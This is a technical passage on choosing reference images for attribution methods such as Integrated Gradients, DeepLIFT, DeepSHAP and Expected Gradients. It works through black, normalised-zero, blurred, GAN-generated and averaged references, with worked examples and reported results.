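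Sturmfels and colleagues also let readers pick a colour from a simplified version of a photograph and fill the reference with it. Pixels of that colour are then not highlighted, even where they are part of the main object. The researchers conclude that every constant colour has this problem. This follows from the formula when a pixel matches the reference exactly, so the conclusion does not depend on the number of photographs. However, they show too few photographs to establish how often the affected pixels matter to the network.

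*Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) reports the same failure for black pixels, also with Inception V4, and likewise says that the problem applies to any constant reference. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives the example of a black camera, whose pixels can receive no credit when the reference is black.

Pixels close to the reference also lose credit. On a scale from 0 to 255, a very dark grey pixel of 20 differs from a black reference by 20 and a white pixel by 255, so if their multipliers are equal, the white pixel scores almost 13 times as much. In the examples in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, attribution maps made with a zero reference mostly fail to highlight dark objects.

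No single colour suits every photograph in a dataset as varied as ImageNet. Choosing grey instead of black causes the same problem for different objects. The black and white parts of the killer whale both differ from mid-grey by half the intensity range, in opposite directions, so both can receive credit. But a stone wall or an elephant may receive almost none, because they are close to grey.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan applied Integrated Gradients with a black reference to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The scores concentrated on a few spots that appeared to be lesions, with negative scores inside the lesions and positive ones around their edges. They inferred that the network focuses on the lesions' boundaries. They show no scores for another reference colour, so it is unclear whether the contrast between inside and edge depends on the choice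 of black.

### Whether a matching pixel should score zero

Defenders of the fixed reference reply that a pixel matching the reference should, by definition, score zero. The reference represents absent features, so a matching pixel counts as absent and should not appear important. Sturmfels and colleagues acknowledge that this property is central to what a reference is, and that the inventors of Integrated Gradients knew of it. Lundberg and Lee made it one of the axioms from which they derive their scores.

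An example in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* shows what such a zero means. The network computes $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, and both inputs are 1. With the reference $(0, 0)$, Integrated Gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. With the reference $(1, 0)$, it gives $x_1$ a score of 0 and $x_2$ a score of 1. The network still depends on $x_1$, since the output would fall to 0 if $x_1$ were 0. But $x_1$ was already 1 in the reference, so only $x_2$ had to change to raise the output from 0 to 1. Both sets of scores are valid, because they measure each input's contribution to the change from a different reference.

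By the same reasoning, a map that leaves out the whale's black skin can correctly describe how the output changes between a black image and the photograph, because the skin is black in both. The reply is therefore a sound defence of the arithmetic, but it doesn't show that black is a good way to represent a missing whale, which is what the critics dispute.

Sturmfels and colleagues illustrate this with a medical example. Suppose a model has learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous, and a patient's level is 0, which would be fatal. With a reference of all zeros, blood sugar gets a score of 0, even though it is the reason the model predicts danger. A black pixel in a photograph is a meaningful measurement, just as a blood sugar level of 0 is. Kindermans and colleagues similarly object that Gradient×Input multiplies by the pixel value, which restricts credit to non-zero inputs without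 justification.

Under a fixed reference, a pixel can score zero either because the network did not use it or because it has the same colour as the reference. With a black reference, a reader therefore can't conclude that the network did not use the dark areas of a photograph just because they are unhighlighted.

### What a tensor of zeros looks like after normalisation

An all-zero reference is not black if preprocessing subtracts an average colour, and for ImageNet classifiers the difference is easy to calculate. PyTorch's documentation for ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, gives the usual steps for turning a photograph into a tensor, the array of numbers that the network receives. The software resizes the photograph, crops it to 224 by 224 pixels and rescales its values to between 0 and 1. It then subtracts a mean from each channel and divides by a standard deviation. For a channel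 with the original value $v$ between 0 and 255, the network receives

$$z = \frac{v/255 - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = (0.485,\ 0.456,\ 0.406), \quad \sigma = (0.229,\ 0.224,\ 0.225),$$

where the three numbers are for red, green and blue. A value of $z = 0$ corresponds to $v = 255\mu$, which is the colour (124, 116, 104), a slightly brownish grey. Black becomes $-\mu/\sigma$, or about (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80).

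| Reference | Original colour | Rescaled to 0–1 | After ImageNet normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (−2.12, −2.04, −1.80) |
| ImageNet mean colour | (124, 116, 104) | (0.485, 0.456, 0.406) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Mid-grey | (127.5, 127.5, 127.5) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | (0.07, 0.20, 0.42) |
| White | (255, 255, 255) | (1, 1, 1) | (2.25, 2.43, 2.64) |

The means and standard deviations come from a sample of ImageNet's training photographs. According to an older page of the PyTorch documentation, the record of which photographs were sampled has been lost. The constants therefore cannot be recomputed exactly, but the published values are enough to reproduce the grey.

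Two papers that report a "zero reference" may therefore have used different images. If one group only rescales its photographs to the range 0 to 1, its zeros are black, and the killer whale's black skin receives no credit. If another group also normalises them, its zeros are the brownish grey (124, 116, 104). The black skin then differs from the reference by about 2 units in each channel, nearly as much as the white patches do in the other direction, so it can receive credit, while pixels of that grey receive none.

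Kindermans and colleagues, who showed the same problem with shifted digits, also compared attribution maps of ImageNet photographs for the network VGG16. They used two references for each of two methods, and the maps differed visibly. They warn that users who don't know what a reference implies can easily misrepresent a model by accident.

Software defaults make the confusion more likely. According to its documentation, Captum's *DeepLift* uses zero for every input value if the user supplies no reference. The accompanying example passes no reference, and its inputs have the same format as CIFAR-10, with three channels, 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes. Because the zeros apply to whatever the network receives, the default reference is the mean colour if the photograph goes through ImageNet normalisation beforehand, but black if the normalisation is the network's first layer.

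Captum also accepts a single number as the reference for every input value, but this cannot produce black after ImageNet normalisation, because black needs a different number in each channel. Setting every value to −2 comes close, at about (7, 2, −11) on the original scale, but the blue value is below the minimum of 0. For exact black, the user has to pass a preprocessed black image, which can serve a whole batch.

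Captum can report the gap between the sum of the scores and the difference in output, but this doesn't reveal a mistaken reference, because completeness holds for the brownish grey just as it does for black. The only safeguard is for researchers to report the reference's colour as it was before preprocessing and which preprocessing they applied.

### Fixed references for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

Sabih, Hannig and Teich (2020), in *Utilizing Explainable AI for Quantization and Pruning of Deep Neural Networks*, used DeepLIFT to find the parts of image classifiers that they could remove with little loss of accuracy. They describe the reference as showing what the network would predict if it could not see the features, and recommend black for MNIST. For CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, they list several possible references without choosing one. The table gives their fixed options alongside those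 in the other works.

| Source | Images | Fixed reference |
|---|---|---|
| *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* | ImageNet, with the network GoogLeNet | black |
| *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* | ImageNet, with Inception V4 | black |
| Sturmfels and colleagues | ImageNet, with Inception V4 | black, and other single colours for comparison |
| Sabih and colleagues | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet | all zeros, or the mean training image with or without noise |
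| *Captum A Unified And Generic Model Interpretability Library For PyTorch* | image classification in general | black, white or their average |
| Captum | example in the format of CIFAR-10 | all zeros by default |

Sabih and colleagues list the all-zero image and the mean image as separate options, but the two can be nearly the same after normalisation. The mean image averages the training photographs at each position, while a tensor of zeros in normalised data represents the average colour everywhere. In their own experiment on flower photographs, Sabih and colleagues used blurred copies of the inputs instead. Koenen and Wright consider the background colour or a blurred copy reasonable for images, and note that many users take zeros. The background colour is a straightforward choice for digits or for products photographed against a plain backdrop, but most ImageNet photographs have no single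 background colour.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the taxonomy from 2026, criticises both zero and mean references. It calls the zero reference "often pathological" for image models, because black pixels are themselves features and the scores mix a pixel's importance to the model with its difference from zero. The mean reference lies on or near the data distribution, but it can still be highly atypical. For ImageNet, the taxonomy describes it as a uniform grey image.

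The taxonomy takes these criticisms from Sturmfels and colleagues' catalogue of references and adds no experiments. Its objection to zeros applies only if zeros represent black. After ImageNet normalisation they represent the mean colour, so the objection to the mean reference applies instead. Another drawback of black is that it is an extreme, so every input difference has the same sign and the brightest pixels have the largest differences. The mean colour is near the middle of the range and treats dark and bright objects more evenly, so it is the better default for photographs if a user must have a single colour. However, it still gives no credit to objects of that colour, and a uniform grey image represents a photograph with its subject removed no better than a black one does.

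## Choosing the reference to fit the question

If no single colour can stand for a missing subject, users may do better to decide first what they want to know, as the DeepLIFT paper recommends. The reference is whatever the user wants to compare the photograph with, so scores from two references can differ without contradicting each other.

Even a linear model's attributions depend on the reference. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022) point out in *Carefully choose the baseline* that in the model $y = \sum_i w_i x_i$, input $i$ contributes $w_i(x_i - x_i^0)$ relative to a reference $x^0$, which reduces to $w_i x_i$ when the reference is zero. Knowing every weight therefore doesn't tell a user which reference to choose.

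### Keep what does not matter, scramble what does

Avanti Shrikumar, DeepLIFT's lead author, turned this view into a rule in May 2018, in the online discussion *Queries on implementing DeepLIFT*. A user had asked how to choose a reference image, and whether to use the mean of the training data or add noise. Shrikumar replied that the choice depends on the question. The reference should scramble the properties the user cares about and keep the rest. For DNA, Shrikumar's group does this by shuffling each sequence.

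The rule works because a property that is the same in the image and the reference gets no credit. A greyscale copy of the photograph keeps the outlines and brightness but removes the colour, so a user who cares about colour could use it as the reference. In the earlier example, the orange-red pixel $(1, 0.2, 0)$ feeds the unit $\mathrm{ReLU}(2R - G - B - 0.5)$. The pixel's greyscale reference value is the average of its channels, $(0.4, 0.4, 0.4)$. Its red, green and blue channels then score 0.87, 0.14 and 0.29, which add up to the unit's whole output of 1.3. If the pixel lies in the middle of a large area of its own colour, a blurred copy leaves it unchanged, so all three channels score 0. The unit responds to colour just as strongly in both cases, but the scores from the blurred reference don't show it.

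### The CIFAR-10 comparison

In Appendix L of the 2017 DeepLIFT paper, Shrikumar compares two references for a CIFAR-10 classifier. The outlines of objects stand out when the reference is a blurred copy of the input, but a black reference gives more confusing results, "possibly because the net is also highlighting color". The DeepLIFT software documentation gives the same account.

Shrikumar's explanation is plausible. A blurred copy keeps the broad areas of colour and removes the detail, so the scores mostly reflect detail. A black image removes both, so the scores reflect both. But Shrikumar offers this only as a possibility, and the clearer map from the blurred reference is not necessarily better. If the network relies on colour, the confusing map from the black reference includes real information about this that the clearer map leaves out. People also expect an explanation of an object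 to follow its outline, so outlines look convincing whether or not the network depends on them.

This comparison by eye is far from a calibration procedure, since Shrikumar's account gives no rule for how strongly to blur and no measure of success. The documentation recommends running the network on the chosen reference to check that the output is what you would expect, and considering averaging the scores over several references. It also invites suggestions for other kinds of data.

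### What a blurred reference leaves out

Blurring replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it. The effect on an edge is easy to follow in a row of grey pixels, where 1 is white and 0 is black. Here each blurred value is the plain average of a pixel and its two neighbours:

| | White side | White side | Last white pixel | First black pixel | Black side | Black side |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
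| Image | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Blurred copy | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 |
| Difference | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | −1/3 | 0 | 0 |

Only the two pixels beside the edge can receive any credit. Suppose the edge detector $\mathrm{ReLU}(p_1 - p_2 - 0.2)$ is applied to them. The input to its ReLU is 0.13 for the blurred copy and 0.8 for the image, so the ReLU is active in both cases and its multiplier is 1. Each pixel scores 1/3. A black reference gave all the credit to the white pixel and a white reference gave it all to the black one, so an even split is an improvement for a unit that detects contrast. The total is 0.67 instead of 0.8 because a faint edge remains after blurring.

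Sturmfels and colleagues find blur attractive because it matches how people imagine missing information, but they warn that it favours fine detail, since a pixel that resembles its neighbours may get less credit than one that stands out. A blurred reference is therefore little help with their killer whale. The middle of a large black area is still black after blurring, so it scores close to zero, just as it does with a black reference. The same happens inside any flat area, whatever its colour, whereas a constant reference hides objects of one colour.

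The strength of the blur is another choice. With a very weak blur, the reference is almost the same as the photograph, and all the scores shrink towards zero. With a very strong blur, the reference is close to the photograph's average colour and has the same problem as any other constant colour. Sturmfels and colleagues used a smoothing constant of 20 in their tests and called their settings "somewhat arbitrary". On a CIFAR-10 image, which is only 32 pixels wide, the same constant would leave little besides the average colour.

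Completeness can be used to check how much a blurred reference leaves out. Suppose a network's fire engine logit is 14 for a photograph, 9 for a blurred copy and 1 for a plain grey image. With the blurred reference, the scores add up to 5. The map leaves out the rise of 8 between the grey image and the blurred copy, which presumably comes from the large red area. If the logit for the blurred copy were 2, the scores would add up to 12 of the 13 units between the grey image and the photograph, so the blurred reference would leave out very little. This check takes two extra runs of the network and is a better guide to the role of colour than the appearance of the map.

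### The maximum-distance reference

Sturmfels and colleagues also constructed a maximum-distance reference, which gives every channel the valid value farthest from its value in the photograph. On a scale from 0 to 1, that is 0 for any value above 0.5 and 1 for any value below it. Every channel then differs from the photograph by at least half the range, so the whale's black skin and white patches can both receive credit.

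However, this reference is a harsh negative of the photograph, in which the whale is white with black patches and its outline is unchanged. As Sturmfels and colleagues point out, the reference contains a lot of information about the original image, so the scores no longer explain the prediction relative to a lack of information. By Shrikumar's rule, it would be a poor choice for a user interested in outlines, because it preserves them.

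It can also create edges that aren't in the photograph. Greys of 0.49 and 0.51 look identical, but their reference values are 1 and 0. Their differences from the reference are therefore −0.51 and 0.51, so if their multipliers are equal, one pixel counts towards the class and the other counts equally against it. An evening sky that fades smoothly through mid-grey could show a sharp boundary in the attribution map.

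### Why an apple and not an orange

Users often want to know why the network chose one class over another. Shih, Tien and Karnin (2021), in *GANMEX*, give the example of apples and oranges. Both are round, so an explanation of why the network chose apple over orange should rest on colour, even if roundness is good evidence for an apple in general.

The usual approach keeps an ordinary reference, such as black, and explains the difference between the two classes' outputs. Shih and colleagues argue that this achieves little, because the probability of "orange" stays near zero as a black image gradually turns into an apple. The attribution scores for "orange" are therefore also near zero, and subtracting them changes almost nothing. In their experiments with an all-zero reference, changing the comparison class altered the maps only marginally.

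They propose to use the closest realistic image of the other class. For a photograph $x$ and a target class $c$, the reference is

$$B_c(x) = \arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \Big( \lVert x - \tilde{x} \rVert - \log R(\tilde{x}) - \log S_c(\tilde{x}) \Big),$$

where $R$ is the probability that an image is realistic and $S_c$ is the classifier's own probability for the target class. The distance term keeps everything that need not change. Without the term for realism, the minimum could be the original photograph with a tiny perturbation that fools the classifier, much like the altered microscope image described earlier.

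Shih and colleagues produce such images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other, one to generate images and the other to tell them from real ones. They start from StarGAN, an existing system that converts images from one class to another. They replace the part of StarGAN that predicts an image's class with the classifier being explained, keeping its weights fixed, and add a penalty for changing the photograph more than necessary.

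Both changes proved necessary. To test the penalty, the researchers coloured handwritten digits red, green or blue at random and trained a classifier to recognise the digit. Colour is irrelevant to this task, so a good reference should have the same colour as the input. The generated digits kept their colour with the penalty, but without it they could change colour as well as shape, so a user would see differences that have nothing to do with the digit. To test the other change, they let the GAN learn its own class predictor. Its references looked similar, but the attribution maps changed little when the researchers replaced the classifier's weights with random numbers, so the maps were not specific to the classifier.

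### GANMEX on colour images

Shih and colleagues compared several references on photographs of apples and oranges, using both DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients. References with every pixel at zero or at the maximum value often produced maps that gave credit to the background. With blurred references, the maps mostly highlighted the edges of the fruit, which wrongly suggests that the network relies on shape. With GANMEX references, the maps covered the whole fruit and little of the background.

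Blur therefore performs poorly here, although it gave the clearer maps in Shrikumar's comparison. The two findings are compatible because an orange is still orange after blurring, so a blurred reference cannot reveal the role of colour, which Shih and colleagues wanted to see. However, they judged the maps by their expectation that the classifier relies on colour, which they did not establish independently. The background is also tidy partly because the generator leaves some of the photograph unchanged. The difference from the reference is zero there, and so is the score, even if the network relies heavily on those pixels.

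The GANMEX researchers also tried using the most similar training image of the target class as the reference, on photographs of house numbers and on CIFAR-10. In CIFAR-10, that image often had little in common with the input, and the attribution maps highlighted seemingly random areas. GANMEX's references kept more of the shared content. The researchers also used GANMEX to examine the classifier's mistakes. When it mistook a ship for an aeroplane, for example, the maps highlighted the ship's pointed front and the missing horizon.

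They also measured the effect, on images made by pasting objects onto background scenes. Each combination of object and scene was a class of its own. If two classes have the same scene, only the object can distinguish them, and if they have the same object, only the scene can. Shih and colleagues took the average size of the scores in the shared part of the image and divided it by the average in the part that differs. Lower is better, and 1 means that both parts received equal credit per pixel. The results for Integrated Gradients, and for a version that averages over many references, were:

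| Reference | Only the object differs | Only the scene differs |
|---|---|---|
| All zeros | 0.711 | 2.440 |
| Most similar training image of the target class | 0.850 | 1.254 |
| Random training images of the target class, averaged | 0.610 | 1.074 |
| GANMEX | 0.459 | 1.027 |

The all-zero reference did worst when only the scene differed, giving the shared object 2.4 times as much credit per pixel as the scene. GANMEX reduced this ratio to 1.027, so the object still got slightly more credit per pixel than the scene. Random images of the target class did almost as well as GANMEX.

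A more serious problem is that the measure can give a perfect result for any classifier, including an untrained one. If a reference matched the photograph exactly in the shared part, every score there would be zero, and so would the ratio. The numbers show that GANMEX references isolate the differences between two classes fairly well, but they are weaker evidence that the network uses those differences.

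Users also have to train a GAN for each classifier they want to explain. Shih and colleagues report that its quality depends on the number of classes, the number of training images per class, image size and task difficulty. They leave tasks with many classes as an open question, so the method is hard to recommend for ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

### Healthy tissue as the reference for a tumour

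*Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (Vu, Vo and colleagues, 2025) uses real data from the opposite class as the reference. Its networks classify scans of tissue slides, for instance as containing a tumour or not. Because the scans are very large, software cuts them into patches, and a pretrained network converts each patch into a list of features. The attribution method scores these features, so its maps show which patches mattered but don't score individual pixels or colour channels.

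Vu and colleagues found the common references limited in this setting. A list of zeros can be out-of-distribution (unlike anything in the training data) and may have an unintended meaning as a set of features. The average over the dataset leans towards the most common class. Random patches may come from the same class as the slide, which would hide what the user wants to see. So for a slide with a tumour, the researchers draw patches from 30 slides without one.

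Contrastive Integrated Gradients also explains a different quantity, the squared distance between the logits for the slide and the logits for the reference, instead of the logit of one class. The test starts with patches from the opposite class and replaces them with the slide's own patches, highest-scoring first. A map does well if the network soon predicts the slide's true class. The table gives some of the results on this accuracy measure, where higher is better. CLAM is a widely used classifier for tissue slides.

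| Method | Breast cancer in lymph nodes, CLAM | Breast cancer in lymph nodes, simpler network | Squamous cell lung cancer, CLAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, no reference | 0.893 | 0.961 | 0.396 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.891 | 0.962 | 0.396 |
| Contrastive Integrated Gradients | 0.950 | 0.965 | 0.603 |

The new method clearly outperforms the others with CLAM and matches them on the simpler network. But these results don't test the choice of reference, because both versions of Integrated Gradients used the same opposite-class patches. The only hint about the reference is that ordinary Integrated Gradients with an opposite-class reference did no better than the plain gradient, which uses no reference. The test also starts from opposite-class patches, so it relies on the same idea of what a missing tumour looks like as the reference does.

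### Whether users can choose the answer they want

Freedom to choose the question lets people choose a reference that favours the answer they want. Someone who wants to show that a classifier recognises birds by their shape can pick a blurred reference and publish maps full of outlines. Large flat areas of plumage would score close to zero because of the reference, even if the network relied on their colour.

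One argument for an explicit reference is that it at least shows readers which question the attribution answers. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) make this point about neural networks for weather and climate in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*. In Gradient×Input and LRP, the zero reference is implicit.

Mamalakis and colleagues go further and call the dependence on the reference "actually beneficial". They trained a network to estimate the Earth's average temperature from a map of one year's temperatures, while ignoring natural fluctuations such as El Niño. For a simulated map of 2022 the network returned 15.4°C. They explained that one number with four references:

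| Reference | Output for reference | What the scores explain | Where most of the credit went |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0°C | why 15.4°C and not 0°C | between 55°S and 55°N |
| Average of 1850–1880 | 14.1°C | why 2022 was 1.3°C warmer | mid-latitudes, including the Himalayas and North America |
| The year 2025 | 15.7°C | why 2022 was 0.3°C cooler | North Pacific and Southern Ocean |
| Average of 2070–2100 | 18°C | why 2022 was 2.6°C cooler | much of the globe, with negative scores |

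The Himalayas matter a great deal when the reference is the nineteenth century and little when it is zero. For each reference, Integrated Gradients and DeepSHAP gave almost identical maps, so the variation comes from the reference, not the method. A much deeper network produced very similar results. Mamalakis and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the reference and never compare methods that use different references.

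Higgs and colleagues tested more directly whether such differences are real. They trained a network to forecast Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that weather researchers often study. Because the equations are known exactly, they could calculate what each kind of attribution method should return without using the network. The sizes of the scores correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the calculation for their own kind of method, apart from one variant of LRP, and at only 0.19 to 0.33 with the calculation for a different kind. The test supports the general claim that different methods measure different things, but it does not isolate the effect of the reference, because the kinds of method also differ in other ways.

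Stating the reference makes a misleading choice easier to spot but doesn't prevent one. A reader who knows that a map used a blurred reference still can't tell whether the researchers tried other references and discarded them. Choosing the reference before looking at any maps would be a stronger safeguard. It also helps if the comparison is meaningful outside the attribution method. Climate scientists already compare the present with the nineteenth century, but few people need to compare a photo of a bird with a blurred copy. Even in geoscience, the choice is not simple. Higgs and colleagues list a seasonal average, another forecast and another simulation as possible neutral states, and warn that an average state may never occur in reality.

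Mamalakis and colleagues also limit their argument. They say that in classification the classes already supply the "as opposed to", so one reference without any information should be enough. That would spare users of image classifiers most of the choice, but the experiments with apples and oranges are evidence against this. Naming two classes determines which outputs to compare, but not which image to use as the reference. Even references without any information can give different results, as black, white and mid-grey did for the orange-red pixel.

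## Averaging over many references

If no single image can represent a missing feature, users can compare the photograph with many images and average the scores. A black bird gets no credit when the reference is black, but it gets some with most other references. Sturmfels and colleagues describe this as a different idea of what "missing" means. The user assumes that an unknown pixel's value follows some distribution, instead of setting it to 0.

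Averaging over many references has a precedent in work on DNA, where DeepLIFT's developers use shuffled sequences as references. A sequence can be shuffled in many ways, and no single shuffle is the obvious one to use. tangermeme, a software package for models of biological sequences, runs its version of DeepSHAP on sequence-reference pairs. Photographs have no good equivalent, because shuffling the pixels keeps the colours but turns the picture into noise.

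### Expected Gradients and DeepSHAP

Erion, Janizek and colleagues (2019), in *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors and expected gradients*, introduced a version of Integrated Gradients that averages over references from a distribution $D$. If $r$ is a random reference from $D$, the score of input $i$ is

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\,r \sim D,\ \alpha \sim U(0,1)}\left[(x_i - r_i)\,\frac{\partial F\big(r + \alpha(x - r)\big)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

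Computing Integrated Gradients in full for every reference would be slow. But the formula averages over both the reference and the position $\alpha$ on the line, so a single set of $k$ random draws can estimate both averages at once:

$$\mathrm{EG}_i(x) \approx \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \big(x_i - r_i^{(j)}\big)\,\frac{\partial F\big(r^{(j)} + \alpha_j(x - r^{(j)})\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

For each draw, the software picks a reference and a random point between it and the photograph, then calculates the gradient at that point. A hundred draws take a hundred gradient calculations, even if each uses a different reference.

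The exact scores add up to $F(x) - \mathbb{E}[F(r)]$, the output for the photograph minus the average output for the references. If a photograph has a fire engine logit of 14 and the references are random training photographs with an average logit of 1, the method divides 13 among the pixels. The average is the same for every photograph, so the totals of different maps are comparable, as they are with one fixed reference.

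DeepSHAP does the same for DeepLIFT. As Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* explain, it runs DeepLIFT against each reference in a set and averages the results. With $K$ references and the multipliers $m_i^{(k)}$ that each one produces,

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(x_i - r_i^{(k)}\big)\,m_i^{(k)}, \qquad \sum_i \phi_i = F(x) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}F\big(r^{(k)}\big).$$

The original method, given in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 formulas, instead uses the mean input as a single reference. The two versions agree for a linear model but can differ for a network. Take the orange-red pixel from the earlier example, with an output of 1.3, and use black and pure red as references. Their outputs are 0 and 1.5, so the current method divides $1.3 - 0.75 = 0.55$ among the channels. The mean of the two references is a dark red with an output of 0.5, so the original method divides $1.3 - 0.5 =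 0.8$. Researchers who report DeepSHAP scores should therefore say which version they used.

Both versions approximate SHAP values, which measure how the expected output changes as more features become known. The approximation assumes that the features are independent, which is false for neighbouring pixels in a photograph.

### What an average of black and white repairs

In the earlier edge detector example, the white pixel received the whole output of 0.8 with a black reference, and the black pixel received it with a white reference. Averaging the two attributions gives each pixel 0.4, so the map no longer favours one side of the edge.

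The split is even only if both colours are used equally often. With three black references for every white one, the white pixel would get 0.6 and the black pixel 0.2. Sturmfels and colleagues raise the same problem with averaging over constant colours, since the user still has to decide which colours to include and why.

Averaging also does less to cure the method's blindness to particular colours than one might expect. Suppose the white pixel in the pair is mid-grey instead, so that the unit's output is 0.3. The scores are then:

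| Reference | Grey pixel | Black pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.3 | 0 |
| White | −0.3 | 0.6 |
| Average of the two | 0 | 0.3 |

The grey pixel gets nothing, although neither reference is grey. To see why, let $\mu_i$ be the average reference value of input $i$. The DeepSHAP score then splits into two parts:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - \mu_i)\,\mathbb{E}[m_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(r_i, m_i).$$

The first part is zero for any pixel that matches the average of the references. The second depends on whether the multiplier varies with the reference value. The multiplier doesn't vary in the edge detector, where both references give 0.6, or in a linear model, where Lundberg and Lee's formula reduces to $w_i(x_i - \mu_i)$. In both cases, averaging over many references gives the same scores as using their mean as a single reference.

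When the multiplier does vary, a pixel of the average colour can receive credit. For example, if a single unit responds to brightness as $\mathrm{ReLU}(p - 0.3)$, a mid-grey pixel scores 0.2 with a black reference and −0.5 with a white one. Its average score is −0.15, whereas a mid-grey reference would give it 0. Deep networks have many such nonlinear units, so averaging probably helps more in them than in the edge detector, but it isn't guaranteed to give fair credit to objects whose colour is close to the average.

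### Noise or training photographs

Sturmfels and colleagues compare three distributions of reference images for photographs. Uniform noise gives every channel of every pixel a random valid value. Gaussian noise adds a random amount to each value in the original photograph, keeping the result within the valid range. The third distribution draws random images from the training data.

| References | Neighbouring pixels | Colours | Average reference |
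|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform noise | unrelated | all equally likely | mid-grey |
| Gaussian noise around the photograph | unrelated noise on top of the original picture | close to the photograph's own | the photograph itself, apart from clipping |
| Training photographs | related as in real pictures | as common as in the training data | the mean training image |

Both kinds of noise are independent from pixel to pixel. In a real photograph, a pixel in a blue sky almost certainly has blue neighbours, so one of these pixels gives a network most of the information in the others. Sturmfels and colleagues suggest that independent noise breaks up such groups, so the network can no longer rely on one pixel from each. They think this may explain why noise references give smoother maps that highlight the object better.

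With Gaussian noise, the average reference is the photograph itself, so the first part of the formula above is zero for every pixel. In a linear model with unclipped noise, every pixel would score zero on average, however large its weight. In a network, the scores add up to its output for the photograph minus its average output for the noisy copies. If the noise is weak, a red fire engine is still red in every reference, so the scores show little about the role of its colour. If the noise is very strong and clipped to the valid range, the references approach uniform noise.

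There is a close link to SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the image. If $\varepsilon$ is the noise, the reference is $x + \varepsilon$ and its difference from the photograph is $-\varepsilon$. Expected Gradients (EG) and the variant of SmoothGrad (SG) that multiplies gradients by the input then become

$$\mathrm{EG}_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\,\frac{\partial F\big(x + (1-\alpha)\varepsilon\big)}{\partial x_i}\right], \qquad \mathrm{SG}_i = \mathbb{E}\left[(x_i + \varepsilon_i)\,\frac{\partial F(x + \varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right].$$

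Sturmfels and colleagues omit the minus sign, which doesn't affect their maps because they show absolute values. Expected Gradients uses gradients along the whole line between the photograph and its noisy copy, while SmoothGrad uses only those at the noisy copy. SmoothGrad also multiplies by the noisy pixel value instead of the noise alone, so it keeps the implicit zero reference of Gradient×Input.

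Training photographs used as references have realistic colours and preserve the relationship between neighbouring pixels. They also avoid a failure of the black reference, which gives black pixels a score of zero even when the network relies on them. Sturmfels and colleagues altered a set of handwritten digits so that the brightness of the top-left corner encoded the digit, from black for 0 to white for 9. They confirmed that the network relied heavily on this corner by removing it from the test images. Expected Gradients with training images as references highlighted the corner, whereas a black reference would have given it a score of zero in every image of a 0.

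However, training photographs contain objects, sometimes of the same class as the photograph being explained. In CIFAR-10, one training image in ten belongs to any given class, so about a tenth of the random references for a ship are also ships. These references have high outputs for "ship" and reduce the total that the method divides among the pixels. This makes sense if the user wants to know why the network gives this photograph a higher score than a typical one, but less sense if the user wants to know why it recognises a ship at all.

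Expected Gradients also blends each reference with the photograph, producing images that look like double exposures and are unlike anything in the training data. DeepSHAP avoids this because it runs the network only on the photograph and the references, so if the references are training photographs, every input is a real picture.

### How many samples the average needs

Sturmfels and colleagues find that Expected Gradients converges more slowly than Integrated Gradients with the same number of samples. The edge detector shows why. Half of the random references are black and half are white, and the unit is active on the last 80% of the line from either one. A single draw therefore gives the white pixel a score of 1 with probability 0.4 and a score of 0 otherwise. These scores average to the correct value of 0.4, but the estimate has a standard error of about 0.05 after 100 draws and 0.02 after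 500. DeepSHAP gets exactly 0.4 from two backward passes, one for each reference.

When the reference distribution is a large set of photographs such as ImageNet, using every image for each explanation is impractical. DeepSHAP users therefore take a sample, and two users with different samples get somewhat different maps. With 100 references, DeepSHAP needs about 100 times as many backward passes as DeepLIFT. Erion and colleagues used 100 samples for their Expected Gradients maps of CIFAR-10 images, while Sturmfels and colleagues used 500 for ImageNet. Neither number is a general standard. Users can check whether their sample is large enough by repeating the calculation with new random draws, which should produce nearly the same maps.

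### Whether averaging beats a single reference

Erion and colleagues compared Expected Gradients with Integrated Gradients on synthetic data that contained no images, using 18 measures of whether a method finds the most important features. Expected Gradients scored higher on 17 of them, but usually by a small margin, such as 3.73 against 3.67. They report a highly significant result ($p = 7.2 \times 10^{-5}$), but their test treats the 18 measures as independent. The measures are variations on the same few ideas, so the test overstates the evidence.

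In *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain*, Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues (2022) compared DeepSHAP with DeepLIFT's Rescale rule on 256 correctly classified images from each dataset. They used a range of measures, most of which mask parts of an image and record how the network's output changes. For each measure, they calculated the share of images on which DeepSHAP did better.

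| Dataset | Images | Network | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | colour, 224 by 224 | ResNet-18 | DeepSHAP better on about 60–80% of images for most measures |
| CIFAR-10 | colour, 32 by 32 | ResNet-20 | much smaller difference |
| MNIST | greyscale, 28 by 28 | small network with two convolutional layers | DeepLIFT better on most images for almost all measures |

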